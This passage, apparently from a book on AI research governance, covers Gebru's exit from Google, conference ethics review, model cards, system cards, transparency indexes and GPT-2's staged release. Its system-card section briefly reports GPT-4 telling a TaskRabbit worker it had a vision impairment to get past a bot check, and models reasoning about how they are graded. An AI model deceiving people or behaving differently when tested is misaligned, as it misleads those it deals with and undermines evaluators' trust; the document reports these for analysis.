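Google says that Gebru resigned, but she says she was fired. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* published their emails, which contain most of both sides' arguments. Dean wrote that Gebru had threatened to leave unless Google met her conditions, and that the company accepted her decision. But she had proposed agreeing on a leaving date later, and Google made her departure immediate.

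Dean also wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before the deadline, though Google requires two weeks for review, and had submitted it without waiting for feedback. Google employees replied in an open letter that most approvals came just before a deadline and 41% came after it. If those figures are right, Gebru's team broke a rule that Google seldom enforced.

Dean also objected that the paper ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, found this odd. He wrote that the company had always checked his submissions for sensitive disclosures, "never for the quality of the literature review". The draft had 128 references, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), and did mention some of the work on efficiency and bias.

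Dean later complained that the paper had cited environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred", which fits the 284-tonne estimate for Google's architecture search. His complaint had merit, but Google's staff didn't publish their detailed correction until 2021. Authors usually fix a missing citation by adding it, and according to the staff letter, the final version wasn't due for over a month. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper. Dean's objections might explain why Google wanted changes, but not why it wouldn't let the authors make them.

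Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop the paper, or why. One employee said that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising. Others suspected that rival teams at Google felt Gebru's group was intruding on their work. Google explained the secrecy by saying that managers feared Gebru would spread their feedback around the company.

Mitchell had tried to save the paper by telling executives that publishing it would help show that Google could police itself. She later wrote a script to search her work email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on February 19, saying she had taken confidential business documents out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing. Because Google's stated reason was the removal of documents,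 her dismissal is weaker evidence of how the company reviewed research than Gebru's.

### Google's review of sensitive topics

Three weeks after Gebru's exit, Reuters reported in *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) that other papers had also run into difficulty and that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics". Employees said the review began in June. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. The sensitive topics also included China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services. Reuters could not determine whether Gebru's paper had gone through this review.

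Google had asked researchers on at least three papers not to cast its technology in a negative light. One paper was about systems that recommend content, as YouTube does. A manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The draft raised concerns that these systems could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarization. The published version instead said that they could promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content", and no longer mentioned any Google product.

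Another of the papers allows a comparison of the two purposes of review. In it, Nicholas Carlini and his co-authors found that a language model can reproduce private and copyrighted text from its training data, including a page of a Harry Potter book. According to an email by Carlini quoted in Reuters' *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021), Google's lawyers had them change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and delete references to Google technology. Carlini called this "Big Brother stepping in". Google replied that the lawyers had corrected inaccurate legal terms.

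The company published the paper, which shows that an outsider can extract personal data from a model. A reviewer worried about misuse would have focused on the extraction method rather than on whether the authors called the result a danger or a risk. The edits Carlini described would protect the company from lawsuits and bad publicity, but they wouldn't protect the people whose data had leaked.

At a staff meeting in February 2021, Dean admitted that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing" and said he had asked a senior colleague, Zoubin Ghahramani, to clarify the rules. Google was also testing a questionnaire to identify risky projects early and promised that most papers would need no extra vetting. Marian Croak, a vice-president who had earlier shown interest in Gebru's paper, took charge of ten teams working on responsible AI.

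These changes made the process more predictable but not more independent. A Google source told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams in future. This may spare researchers surprise orders, but it also gives the people with the most to lose from a critical finding an earlier say in the project. Founding editors of a new AI ethics journal proposed that industry researchers disclose who had vetted their papers and how. Disclosure would not have prevented the edits to Carlini's paper, but it would have alerted readers to the possibility of such edits.

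Outsiders also had some leverage over Google. Some researchers refused to review its papers for conferences, FAccT dropped it as a sponsor, and Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI, turned down a $60,000 Google grant. Google could withstand these losses, but Dean later acknowledged that the dispute had damaged its reputation among people interested in AI ethics.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

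Conferences offer a check that no single employer controls. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, began requiring papers to include a statement on the possible good and bad effects of the work on society. The organisers sent mixed messages about how much the statement mattered. They wrote on one page that they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, and on another that they might reject papers on ethical grounds.

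*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words, and about 10% of authors effectively opted out. The share was 25% among theory papers, though NeurIPS had told theorists they could write that a statement was not applicable. By far the longest statement, at 4,337 words, was OpenAI's discussion of the risks of GPT-3, the large model it had built. The GPT-3 paper won a best paper award days after Gebru lost her job.

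Broader impact statements used words meaning "positive" more often than words meaning "negative", 4.6 times against 3.6 on average. Word counts are a crude measure, but a closer reading supports the finding. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) sorted the effects mentioned in 300 statements. Some authors listed only benefits, while others described the benefits at length and ended with a sentence on possible misuse.

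| Effect mentioned | Share of 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias or fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21.3% |
| Privacy | 19.3% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Labor | 6.3% |
| Media, including misinformation | 6% |

The ethics community's concerns about bias and privacy had clearly reached other researchers. Concern about energy had spread less, and some researchers mentioned the environment to point out that their method saved power. Nanayakkara and colleagues counted eleven kinds of effect, none of which was catastrophe or loss of control. The most common was efficiency, which authors usually presented as a benefit, but someone who fears rapid progress would want to examine a more efficient training method before publication.

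NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021, after authors asked for more guidance and flexibility. One question was whether the authors had discussed possible negative effects. Others called for specific facts rather than general discussion of society. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) describes how authors who had employed crowdworkers had to say whether they had reported the hourly wage and the instructions they gave.

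### Ethics reviewers

The conference also expanded its use of ethics reviewers, specialists who examine papers that ordinary reviewers flag. From 2021 the organisers could reject a paper on ethical grounds alone, according to *Examining responsibility and deliberation* (2022). Samy Bengio, who had left Google for Apple after losing both leaders of his ethics team, co-chaired the process that year.

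*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reported that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The organisers accepted eight papers on condition that their authors fix a problem, and eventually accepted all eight. They rejected one paper from the main programme because its authors couldn't make the necessary changes in time. The chairs called the process "educational, not prohibitive", so they didn't regard the small number of rejections as a failure.

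Inconsistency was a more serious problem. As an experiment, NeurIPS had sent 882 papers to two separate committees. One committee flagged 23 of them and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. If the committees had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been

23 × 22 ÷ 882 ≈ 0.6 papers

The two committees agreed on which papers to flag more often than chance would predict, but when one flagged a paper, the other flagged it only about one time in seven. Late in the process, the organisers searched the submissions for keywords and found papers that nobody had flagged, including some that used datasets their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons.

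By 2023 the number of flagged papers had risen to 502, but the share had fallen to 3.77%, from 4.37% the year before. The chairs (NeurIPS, 2023) took the fall as a sign that researchers were treating ethics more seriously, but it could equally mean that reviewers were noticing fewer problems. Flags for bias rose from 47 to 122, but NeurIPS had also started requiring reviewers to name a specific area of concern, which they had not done for 80 of the papers flagged the year before.

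In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) later studied what happens after a paper is flagged. They used papers from ICLR, another large conference, which publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. They compared the original and re-released versions of 446 papers that had been flagged and either rejected or withdrawn. In 217 cases, the authors had changed nothing related to the concern. In another 153, they had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a paragraph on limitations. They had changed their methods or procedures in only 76 cases (17%), for example by removing identifying details or adding a safety test.

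Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after their papers were rejected. One of the three authors who agreed to an interview called review closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to change the research.

The figure of 83% without substantive change probably overstates the failure, because some flags are mistaken. Of the flagged papers that two ethics reviewers examined at NeurIPS in 2021, about 35% raised no problem for either reviewer, so those papers needed no change. The ICLR study also leaves out projects that authors abandoned after a flag, and papers that the conference accepted, where reviewers had the most leverage. NeurIPS conditionally accepted eight papers in 2021. Their authors risked rejection if they refused the conditions, and all eight papers were eventually accepted.

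Review before publication is difficult largely because reviewers see a paper only after its authors have collected the data and run the experiments. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) therefore proposes a board that examines projects before researchers settle on their data and models. Nishi and colleagues also want authors who resubmit a paper to disclose confidentially any concerns flagged earlier, so that these aren't lost when the paper moves to another conference.

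Neither reform would help with a paper that a company suppresses before submission, and a lab that finds conference reviewers' questions inconvenient can publish on its own website instead. Conferences also aren't fully separate from the companies. More than 16% of the papers at NeurIPS 2020 had an author from Google or another company owned by its parent, Alphabet, and the conference's general chair led a Google research team.

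### Withholding research for safety

OpenAI published most of its research in 2018, but in that year's Charter, a statement of its principles, it predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. Anthropic went further, writing in its 2023 essay on safety that it generally does not publish capabilities research, which makes models better at tasks in general, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

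If a lab discovers how to train the same model with half the arithmetic and publishes the method, every competitor, careful or careless, can do as much as if it had twice the chips. Publishing a better test for deception makes competitors safer. A lab therefore has a reason to share safety findings and withhold those that make training more efficient.

Many findings can advance both safety and capabilities. Training on human feedback grew partly out of safety research and helped turn language models into popular products. An explanation of how a model works may help one reader supervise it and another improve it. Keeping a finding secret also fails if another lab makes the same discovery. Outsiders can't correct errors in unpublished research, and safety researchers elsewhere may waste months repeating it.

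A company that withholds capabilities research for safety also protects its trade secrets. OpenAI acknowledged both motives in 2023, when its GPT-4 technical report left out the model's size, training compute and training methods, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Anthropic gives only the safety reason, but its policy would suit its business even if nobody there worried about catastrophe. An outsider who sees only that a lab has stopped publishing its training methods can't tell whether it did so for safety, commercial advantage or both.

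### Telling safety from commercial secrecy

Safety and commercial motives can be told apart when they lead to different decisions. A lab that cares only about safety would publish evidence that its own model is biased or deceptive, provided that the details didn't help attackers, and would hold back an impressive new training method. A lab that cares only about sales would hold back both. The most informative evidence of a lab's motives is therefore how it handles findings that embarrass it but wouldn't help anyone build a more dangerous system.

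In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Current and former staff said the company was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could use and results that made its Gemini model look worse than others. Google DeepMind replied that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

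A safety policy might cover the innovations, but it would have little reason to cover unflattering comparisons. The six-month embargo is consistent with either a safety or a commercial motive, because it would slow careless developers a little and is also a useful head start in a market where the best open models are three to ten months behind.

In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy. The report cited four people familiar with the matter and said the change had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team. OpenAI said it had widened the scope of its economic research. If Wired's account is accurate, safety does not explain the reluctance, because evidence about lost jobs can't help anyone build a dangerous model. But both reports rely largely on unnamed employees, and a few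 disputed papers can't establish how a company treats its other papers.

By 2026 OpenAI was sharing some information about its progress but not all of its methods. Cotra and colleagues could show that the loss of its models had been falling much faster, but as outsiders they had to consider what might have caused it. Publishing measurements without the methods behind them is a reasonable compromise for a lab worried about acceleration, though a company that wanted to impress investors without helping its rivals would do the same.

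Outsiders could learn more from who makes the decisions and who sees the withheld work. A company worried about misuse can show a dangerous finding in confidence to a government institute or another lab's safety staff, while one protecting a trade secret would rather show nobody. A company could also record its reasons for blocking each paper and let an independent reviewer read them. At Google in 2020, the authors couldn't find out who had objected to their paper. A reviewer with access to those reasons could at least have checked whether the objections were about danger, accuracy or advertising revenue.

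### Critics outside the companies

Gebru decided to work where no employer could object to her research. On December 2, 2021, a year after her exit from Google, she launched the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (DAIR) to counter the influence of large technology companies on AI research. She had told Simonite that researchers needed more outside support so that their choice was not "Do I get paid by the DOD [US Department of Defense] or by Google?" Two more Google employees, Alex Hanna and Dylan Baker, later joined her. Mitchell went to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets.

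DAIR's projects suit an organisation without access to the labs' internal work. One of the first used satellite images to study the legacy of apartheid in South African townships. In 2024 it published a report with two German institutions on the exploitation of workers who label data and moderate content for technology companies. Researchers can interview them without a company's permission. In September 2026 Gebru was among the winners of the Right Livelihood Award, partly for challenging concentrated power in AI.

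DAIR can publish what it finds, but independence doesn't give it the computing power or the unpublished data that Gebru's team could have asked for at Google.

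## Documentation of data and models at release

Before they lost their jobs at Google, Gebru and Mitchell both worked on a way to give outsiders some of the information that companies keep to themselves. They argued that anyone releasing a dataset or model should describe what is in it, whom it was tested on and what it is for. In 2018, they and their colleagues proposed two standard forms for this, one for datasets and one for models. A typical model then did one job, such as spotting smiles in photographs. The companies that train the largest models have since adopted the form for models and changed most of its contents.

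### Datasheets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) took the idea of a datasheet from electronics, where manufacturers publish one for every component so that engineers can check how it behaves before building it into a circuit. Datasets had no equivalent. Joy Buolamwini and Gebru had found that commercial software for telling men from women was nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong up to 33% of the time on darker-skinned women. Buyers of such products received nothing with them that would have revealed the problem.

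A datasheet has seven sections, which roughly follow the life of a dataset:

- **Motivation:** why the creators made it, and who paid.
- **Composition:** what the items are and how many there are, what errors they contain, which groups of people appear and in what proportions, and whether a reader could identify anyone.
- **Collection:** how and when the creators got the data, what they paid the workers, how much energy they used, and whether the people in the data knew about it, agreed and could change their minds.
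- **Preprocessing:** what the creators removed or labelled, and whether they kept the originals.
- **Uses:** what others have done with the data, and what nobody should do with it.
- **Distribution:** who can have it, and under what licence.
- **Maintenance:** who hosts it, corrects errors and looks after old versions.

In a datasheet for LAION-400M, a set of captioned images, the composition section would show that the dataset consists of links to files that may disappear. The preprocessing section would give the minimum CLIP score for including an image, and comparison with the datasheet for LAION-2B would show that LAION lowered the minimum for that dataset.

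Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset creators to read the questions before collecting any data, while they could still change their plans. For the same reason, the researchers didn't want software to fill in the answers. They tested the questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to skip legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them through the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also stopped asking directly whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead.

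"Datasheets for Datasets" acknowledges that datasheets take time and can expose a company to legal risk or reveal proprietary information. They also work less well for data scraped from the web, because dataset creators often can't identify the people in the data or ask for their consent. Most text used to train language models is scraped, so datasheets are least suited to the datasets with the most documentation debt.

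### Model cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a companion document of one or two pages for the finished model. Gebru was a co-author. The card has nine sections, and the paper fills them in for a smile detector:

| Section | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developers, year, version and type of network |
| Intended use | Finding smiling photographs, or adding cartoon smiles; unsuitable for judging emotions |
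| Factors | Age and gender tested; race, skin type, camera and lighting might also matter |
| Metrics | Four kinds of error, with the threshold for counting a face as smiling |
| Evaluation data | A public set of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | A separate part of the same set |
| Quantitative analyses | Error rates by age, by gender, and by both together |
| Ethical considerations | The faces belong to public figures, and the developers inferred nothing new about them |
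| Caveats | No results by race or skin type; only two genders |

The main idea is to report results separately for each group in the quantitative analyses. When the smile detector labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. It also missed a larger share of real smiles among men as a whole.

An invented example shows what a single figure can hide. Suppose a company tests a face classifier on 1,000 photographs:

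| Group | Photographs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| Darker-skinned men | 150 | 6 | 4% |
| Darker-skinned women | 50 | 16 | 32% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 34 | 3.4% |

The company can truthfully advertise 96.6% accuracy. The error rate is 5.3% for women and 11% for darker-skinned people. Only when the results are split by both gender and skin colour is it clear that the product fails for a third of darker-skinned women. The overall accuracy also depends on whom the company chose to photograph. With 250 people from each group, the same classifier would score about 90%.

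Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the need for combined groups with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The women the company hired were white secretaries, and the Black people it hired were men in its factories. The judges reasoned that since it hired many women and many Black people, it couldn't be discriminating against Black women. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend confidence intervals, which matter most for the smallest groups. With 16 errors in 50 photographs, the true error rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 45%.

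From the start, Mitchell and colleagues allowed developers to give only basic facts about proprietary training data, and they used this exception themselves. Their second example was a classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw that scores how toxic a comment is. The classifier's card lists the training data as proprietary but names some sources, including comments from Wikipedia and the *New York Times*. They warned that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and also recommended outside audits.

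Model cards have spread widely, but many are incomplete. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face. Card writers filled in the training section most often, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. When the researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, downloads rose moderately, so developers who want users have some reason to write a good card. Requiring documentation for datasets is also still an aspiration. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations refuse to register any training dataset without a datasheet.

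### BLOOM

The most ambitious attempt to build a large language model by these rules was BLOOM, released in July 2022 by a volunteer collaboration called BigScience. Hugging Face coordinated the more than 1,000 researchers who took part. France provided about €3 million worth of computing on a public supercomputer near Paris. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3.

*The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2022) documents 1.6 terabytes of training text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Participants chose and described the sources of 62% of it. The other 38% came from a web crawl, and fluent speakers helped set the filters for each language. English made up about 30% of the corpus, compared with 93% of GPT-3's training text.

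A group that included Mitchell, by then at Hugging Face, also designed data governance rules, which cover who holds data and who decides about its use. Under their plan, organisations close to the people who produced the text would keep it and set conditions, so that no single company owned everything. In practice, Hugging Face hosted the corpus. Researchers can search it, and apply for parts of it if they accept an ethical charter.

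Anyone can download BLOOM, but its licence forbids 13 kinds of use, such as giving medical advice or predicting whether somebody will commit a crime. BigScience can't see what people do with a model on their own machines, so enforcing the licence depends on someone noticing a violation and going to court.

In *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM* (2022), Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat put the emissions from the electricity that the chips used in training at 24.7 tonnes. Adding the power that the rest of the computing equipment drew brings this to about 39 tonnes, and adding the manufacture of the equipment brings it to 50.5. By the usual formula, training took

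6 × (1.76 × 10¹¹) × (3.66 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.9 × 10²³ operations

This is about a quarter more than GPT-3 needed, yet training GPT-3 emitted 552 tonnes, 14 times BLOOM's 39 tonnes. BLOOM's emissions were lower by a factor of 7.5 because France's electricity is largely nuclear, and by a further factor of 1.9 because training used less energy, mostly thanks to newer chips.

The documentation took about a year of many people's work. BLOOM also did worse in English than some models of similar size, probably because its developers spread the training over many languages and used only about two tokens per parameter, not because of its documentation. Chinchilla's developers used 20 tokens per parameter and published their results less than three weeks after BLOOM's training began.

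BLOOM therefore weakens the claim that nobody can document the data for a model of GPT-3's size. It doesn't refute the claim, because the participants could describe how they had filtered the web crawl but couldn't read it. Commercial developers didn't copy BLOOM, which also showed that such a project needs public computing and hundreds of volunteers and must have no product to sell.

### From model cards to system cards

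OpenAI published a model card for GPT-3 in September 2020 and credited Mitchell and colleagues' paper as its inspiration. In a few pages, the company named the main sources of the training text, including Common Crawl, English Wikipedia and two collections of books. It also warned that the model's output would reflect the people who use the internet, who are not representative of the wider population. Bender and her colleagues gave the same warning the following year.

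In March 2023, OpenAI wrote a 60-page "system card" for GPT-4, so called because it also covers the safeguards around the model. The card still discussed stereotypes and unequal performance between groups, but it also reported tests of whether GPT-4 could help people make weapons or attack computer networks, and whether it could act on its own. In one test, GPT-4 told a worker on the website TaskRabbit that it had a vision impairment, to get help with a puzzle designed to keep out bots. The description of the training data had shrunk to a mention of public and licensed material.

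By late 2026, much of a typical card dealt with the concerns of existential-safety researchers. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) outlines the card Anthropic published for its November models. The chapter on training is followed by chapters on tests for catastrophic risks, cyberattacks, safeguards and agent safety. The card also includes an assessment of the model's welfare and a capability assessment by METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic describes the danger more fully in separate risk reports.

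OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model reasoned about how it would be graded. Unlike a smile detector, such a model may recognise that it is being tested. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting. It also clarified which tests its staff had constructed after training. That clarification is as useful to readers as the description of evaluation data that Mitchell and colleagues wanted, because a good score means less if a model trained on similar cases.

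Changes in the models explain part of the shift. A smile detector has one use, and its developers can list the groups that matter, but a general-purpose model has millions of uses, so reporting every group's results for each one is impossible. Devoting more pages to cyberattacks is also reasonable once a model can carry them out. But neither fact explains why results by group should receive less attention in absolute terms, or why data sources should go unnamed. A lab could run the dialect test of Hofmann and colleagues on every new model and publish the result in one line.

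As a test case, the table compares the 2018 forms with Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and, for data sources, with the June *System Card* (2026) for the previous version. The rows on data composition and on computing and energy rely on Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), who checked everything Anthropic had made public about an older model, Claude 4, for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

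| Item | Anthropic's answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, version and date | Complete | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| Intended use | General use, with some biology and cybersecurity tasks blocked | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| Results by group | Partial: tests for bias | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| Data sources | Partial: a short statement that also covers filtering and the web crawler | Anthropic, June 2026 |
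| Size, languages and subjects of the data | None | Wan and colleagues, on Claude 4 |
| Training compute, energy and emissions | None | Wan and colleagues, on Claude 4 |
| Dangerous abilities and misalignment (not in the 2018 forms) | Extensive tests | Anthropic, September 2026 |

Anthropic may have filled some of the gaps since Claude 4, but its ceiling of 10²⁶ operations for most of its 2026 models is too vague to use for calculating the energy that any one of them used. Bias tests also give only partial information about how a model treats different groups, because they usually measure whether it relies on stereotypes. A model could pass while giving worse answers to people who write in a particular dialect.

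### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have compared developers' disclosures since 2023 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Foundation models are general models that others can adapt to many tasks, and they include all the large language models discussed here. For the index's third edition, published in December 2025, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four concern the resources that went into a model, such as data, labour and energy; 30 concern the model and its release; and 36 concern its use afterwards.

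Seven companies reported on themselves, and the team compiled reports for the other six, using an AI agent to help with the search. Two people then scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could dispute the results or publish more, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average. A company can score high by disclosing a lot about a biased or dangerous model.

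The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI announced the latest result under the title *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, but the averages alone can't establish a decline. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same in 2025, and 55 were new. The team also made several of the others stricter, because companies had been earning points for vague statements, such as that a language model can generate text. The mix of companies changed too, and xAI and Midjourney, which tied for last place, were new.

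Other evidence does point to a real decline. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the team approached in 2024 agreed to submit reports, compared with only 30% in 2025. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, although it was still one of the three most transparent companies. Some of the 2024 improvement may also have been shallow, since companies could earn points by publishing facts for the first time in their reports to the Index.

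The scores by subject are more informative than the average. They show the percentage of indicators that each company satisfied.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | IBM | Average of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company got its data | 25 | 8 | 33 | 100 | 31 |
| Size, make-up and accessibility of data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 15 |
| Computing and energy | 0 | 0 | 11 | 100 | 26 |
| Risks | 60 | 60 | 20 | 100 | 32 |
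| Safeguards built into the model | 80 | 80 | 40 | 80 | 37 |

Anthropic and OpenAI disclose far more about risks and safeguards than about data and energy. This fits the change from model cards to system cards, although the gap may have causes other than the companies' priorities. Ten of the 13 companies published none of the main facts about environmental impact. Meta reported 1,999 tonnes of emissions from training before deducting its clean electricity purchases, about 3.6 times the estimate for GPT-3.

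Outsiders can check little of what the companies report, even on the subjects where the companies do best. Twelve companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only two provided the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Only IBM published a risk evaluation that others could reproduce.

IBM scored 95 overall, the highest score in the Index's history. It is also the kind of company that can most easily be open. IBM reported to the Index that its 8-billion-parameter Granite model cost about $10 million, of which $4 million went to processing data, $2 million to the final training run and the rest to experiments and post-training. Writer, which came second and also sells to businesses, spent $7–8 million. Wan and colleagues found that developers disclosed least about the models thought to have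 used the most computing. Among commercial models, documentation is therefore scarcest at the scale where the critics most wanted it. Size may not be the cause, though, because business customers may demand information that users of a free chatbot don't.

### Why developers withhold training data

The most obvious reason for companies not to disclose their training data is the risk of lawsuits. Authors and publishers can use a list of sources to find out whether a company used their work, and Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle one such case. Wan and colleagues think copyright litigation discourages disclosure across the industry. Companies understandably want to avoid lawsuits, but for everyone else this is a reason to favour disclosure, because secrecy keeps people from finding out whether they have a claim.

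Labs also withhold documentation for competitive reasons. The choice, filtering and mixing of data strongly affect a model's quality, so a full datasheet would show rivals much of how the model was made. OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it withheld the details of GPT-4, and Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* noted that the company had openly said it wouldn't be transparent about most aspects of the model. For training data, the safety argument is strongest for exact details of how a lab filters out text about biological weapons, and much weaker for the share of the text that is in Swahili or what the company paid the people who labelled it.

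Some companies also say that contracts with cloud providers or owners of licensed data prevent disclosure. The Index generally still gives them the point if they explain the restriction. Several companies that declined to take part in 2025 had other reasons. One said its team was too busy to write a report, and another didn't consider itself an AI developer.

Some laws now require a public summary of training data. A company worried about rivals could also let an outside auditor examine the data in confidence. The auditor could check for overlap with test questions, or count how often captions link a group with crime, without making the dataset's composition public. One of the Index's indicators is whether any third party has direct access to a model's training data, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all failed it.

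## Staged release and danger thresholds

Labs usually publish a system card on the same day as the model, after they have decided who can use it. Safety and policy staff in the scaling labs developed a separate practice for making that decision. They first test the model for dangerous abilities, then choose whether to offer it to everyone, to selected users or to nobody. OpenAI tried this publicly with GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic made it a written policy in 2023.

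### GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes. When it announced the model in February 2019, it released only the smallest, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released the rest over the next nine months and called this a staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is OpenAI's own account of the process. Larger models tend to write more coherent text, so the company wanted to learn from each size before it released the next.

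| Month in 2019 | Model released | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper and a blog post, but no training data |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A six-month report |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a better detector |

Four outside groups agreed to study the model in the meantime. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University had GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* article and picked the most readable three or four of every 20 attempts. Readers found text from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. They found text from the two larger models credible about 75% of the time, statistically similar to the real articles. In a second study, software did the filtering instead of people. The largest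 model still did better than the 774-million-parameter model, but the gap was smaller than that between the 774-million and 355-million-parameter models. Readers who noticed mistakes often explained them away, so greater accuracy didn't make the text much more believable.

This was a reasonable argument for releasing the largest model, which would add little to what people could already download. It also means that most of the measured increase in credibility was already publicly available in August, before OpenAI published the second study's results in its final report.

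The Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism trained copies of GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing. The copies soon produced text consistent with each ideology. An existing detector missed most of it, though it almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated. The University of Texas at Austin also studied detection, and the University of Oregon worked on tests for bias.

OpenAI's own best detector was right about 95% of the time on text from the largest model, in a test where half the passages came from GPT-2. That is less useful than it sounds. Suppose GPT-2 wrote 1% of the 10,000 posts on a forum, and the detector makes mistakes equally often on both kinds of text. It would catch 95 of the 100 synthetic posts but also flag 5% of the 9,900 human ones, which is 495. The share of flagged posts that really came from GPT-2 would be

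95 ÷ (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

Five out of six accusations would be false. Solaiman and colleagues expected platforms to rely heavily on other clues, such as how quickly an account produces text and how many accounts share an IP address.

OpenAI also watched public forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no significant attempt to build anything, and the talk had declined by mid-May. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. The company acknowledged that it couldn't observe skilled criminals or governments this way, so it had the weakest evidence about the groups most able to do harm.

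By November there was also less to gain from waiting. A student in Munich had reproduced the largest model and decided, after talking to other researchers, not to publish it. Students at Brown University had published a similar model in August, partly to show that they could.

### Publicity and restricted research

Many researchers thought from the start that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention. Anima Anandkumar, who worked at Nvidia and the California Institute of Technology, publicly accused the company of hyping its model, spreading fear and making the research impossible to reproduce. Hugh Zhang argued in The Gradient, an online magazine, that wide access protects the public better than secrecy does. His example was Photoshop, which people had learned to live with because everyone knows that photographs can be edited.

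OpenAI's monitoring gives the complaint some support. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the forum discussions of misuse to media coverage of the February announcement, so the warning itself had drawn the attention of people who might abuse the model. A desire for publicity alone doesn't explain nine months of monitoring and outside studies, though most of that work took place after the headlines. As far as anyone could see, the danger turned out to be smaller than OpenAI had feared.

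The complaint about reproducibility is better supported. For most of 2019, researchers could test the largest model only under an agreement with OpenAI. Partners had to report on their work every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. They could publish only with OpenAI's written approval, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. This was a much narrower power than Google used against Gebru's paper the following year, but OpenAI decided what counted as a safety ground. The agreement also limited OpenAI's liability but not its partners'.

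Researchers who depend on a company for early access may also hesitate to embarrass it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets a model first. Auditors could then publish unflattering results without worrying that the developer would deny them early access next time.

### Access without the weights

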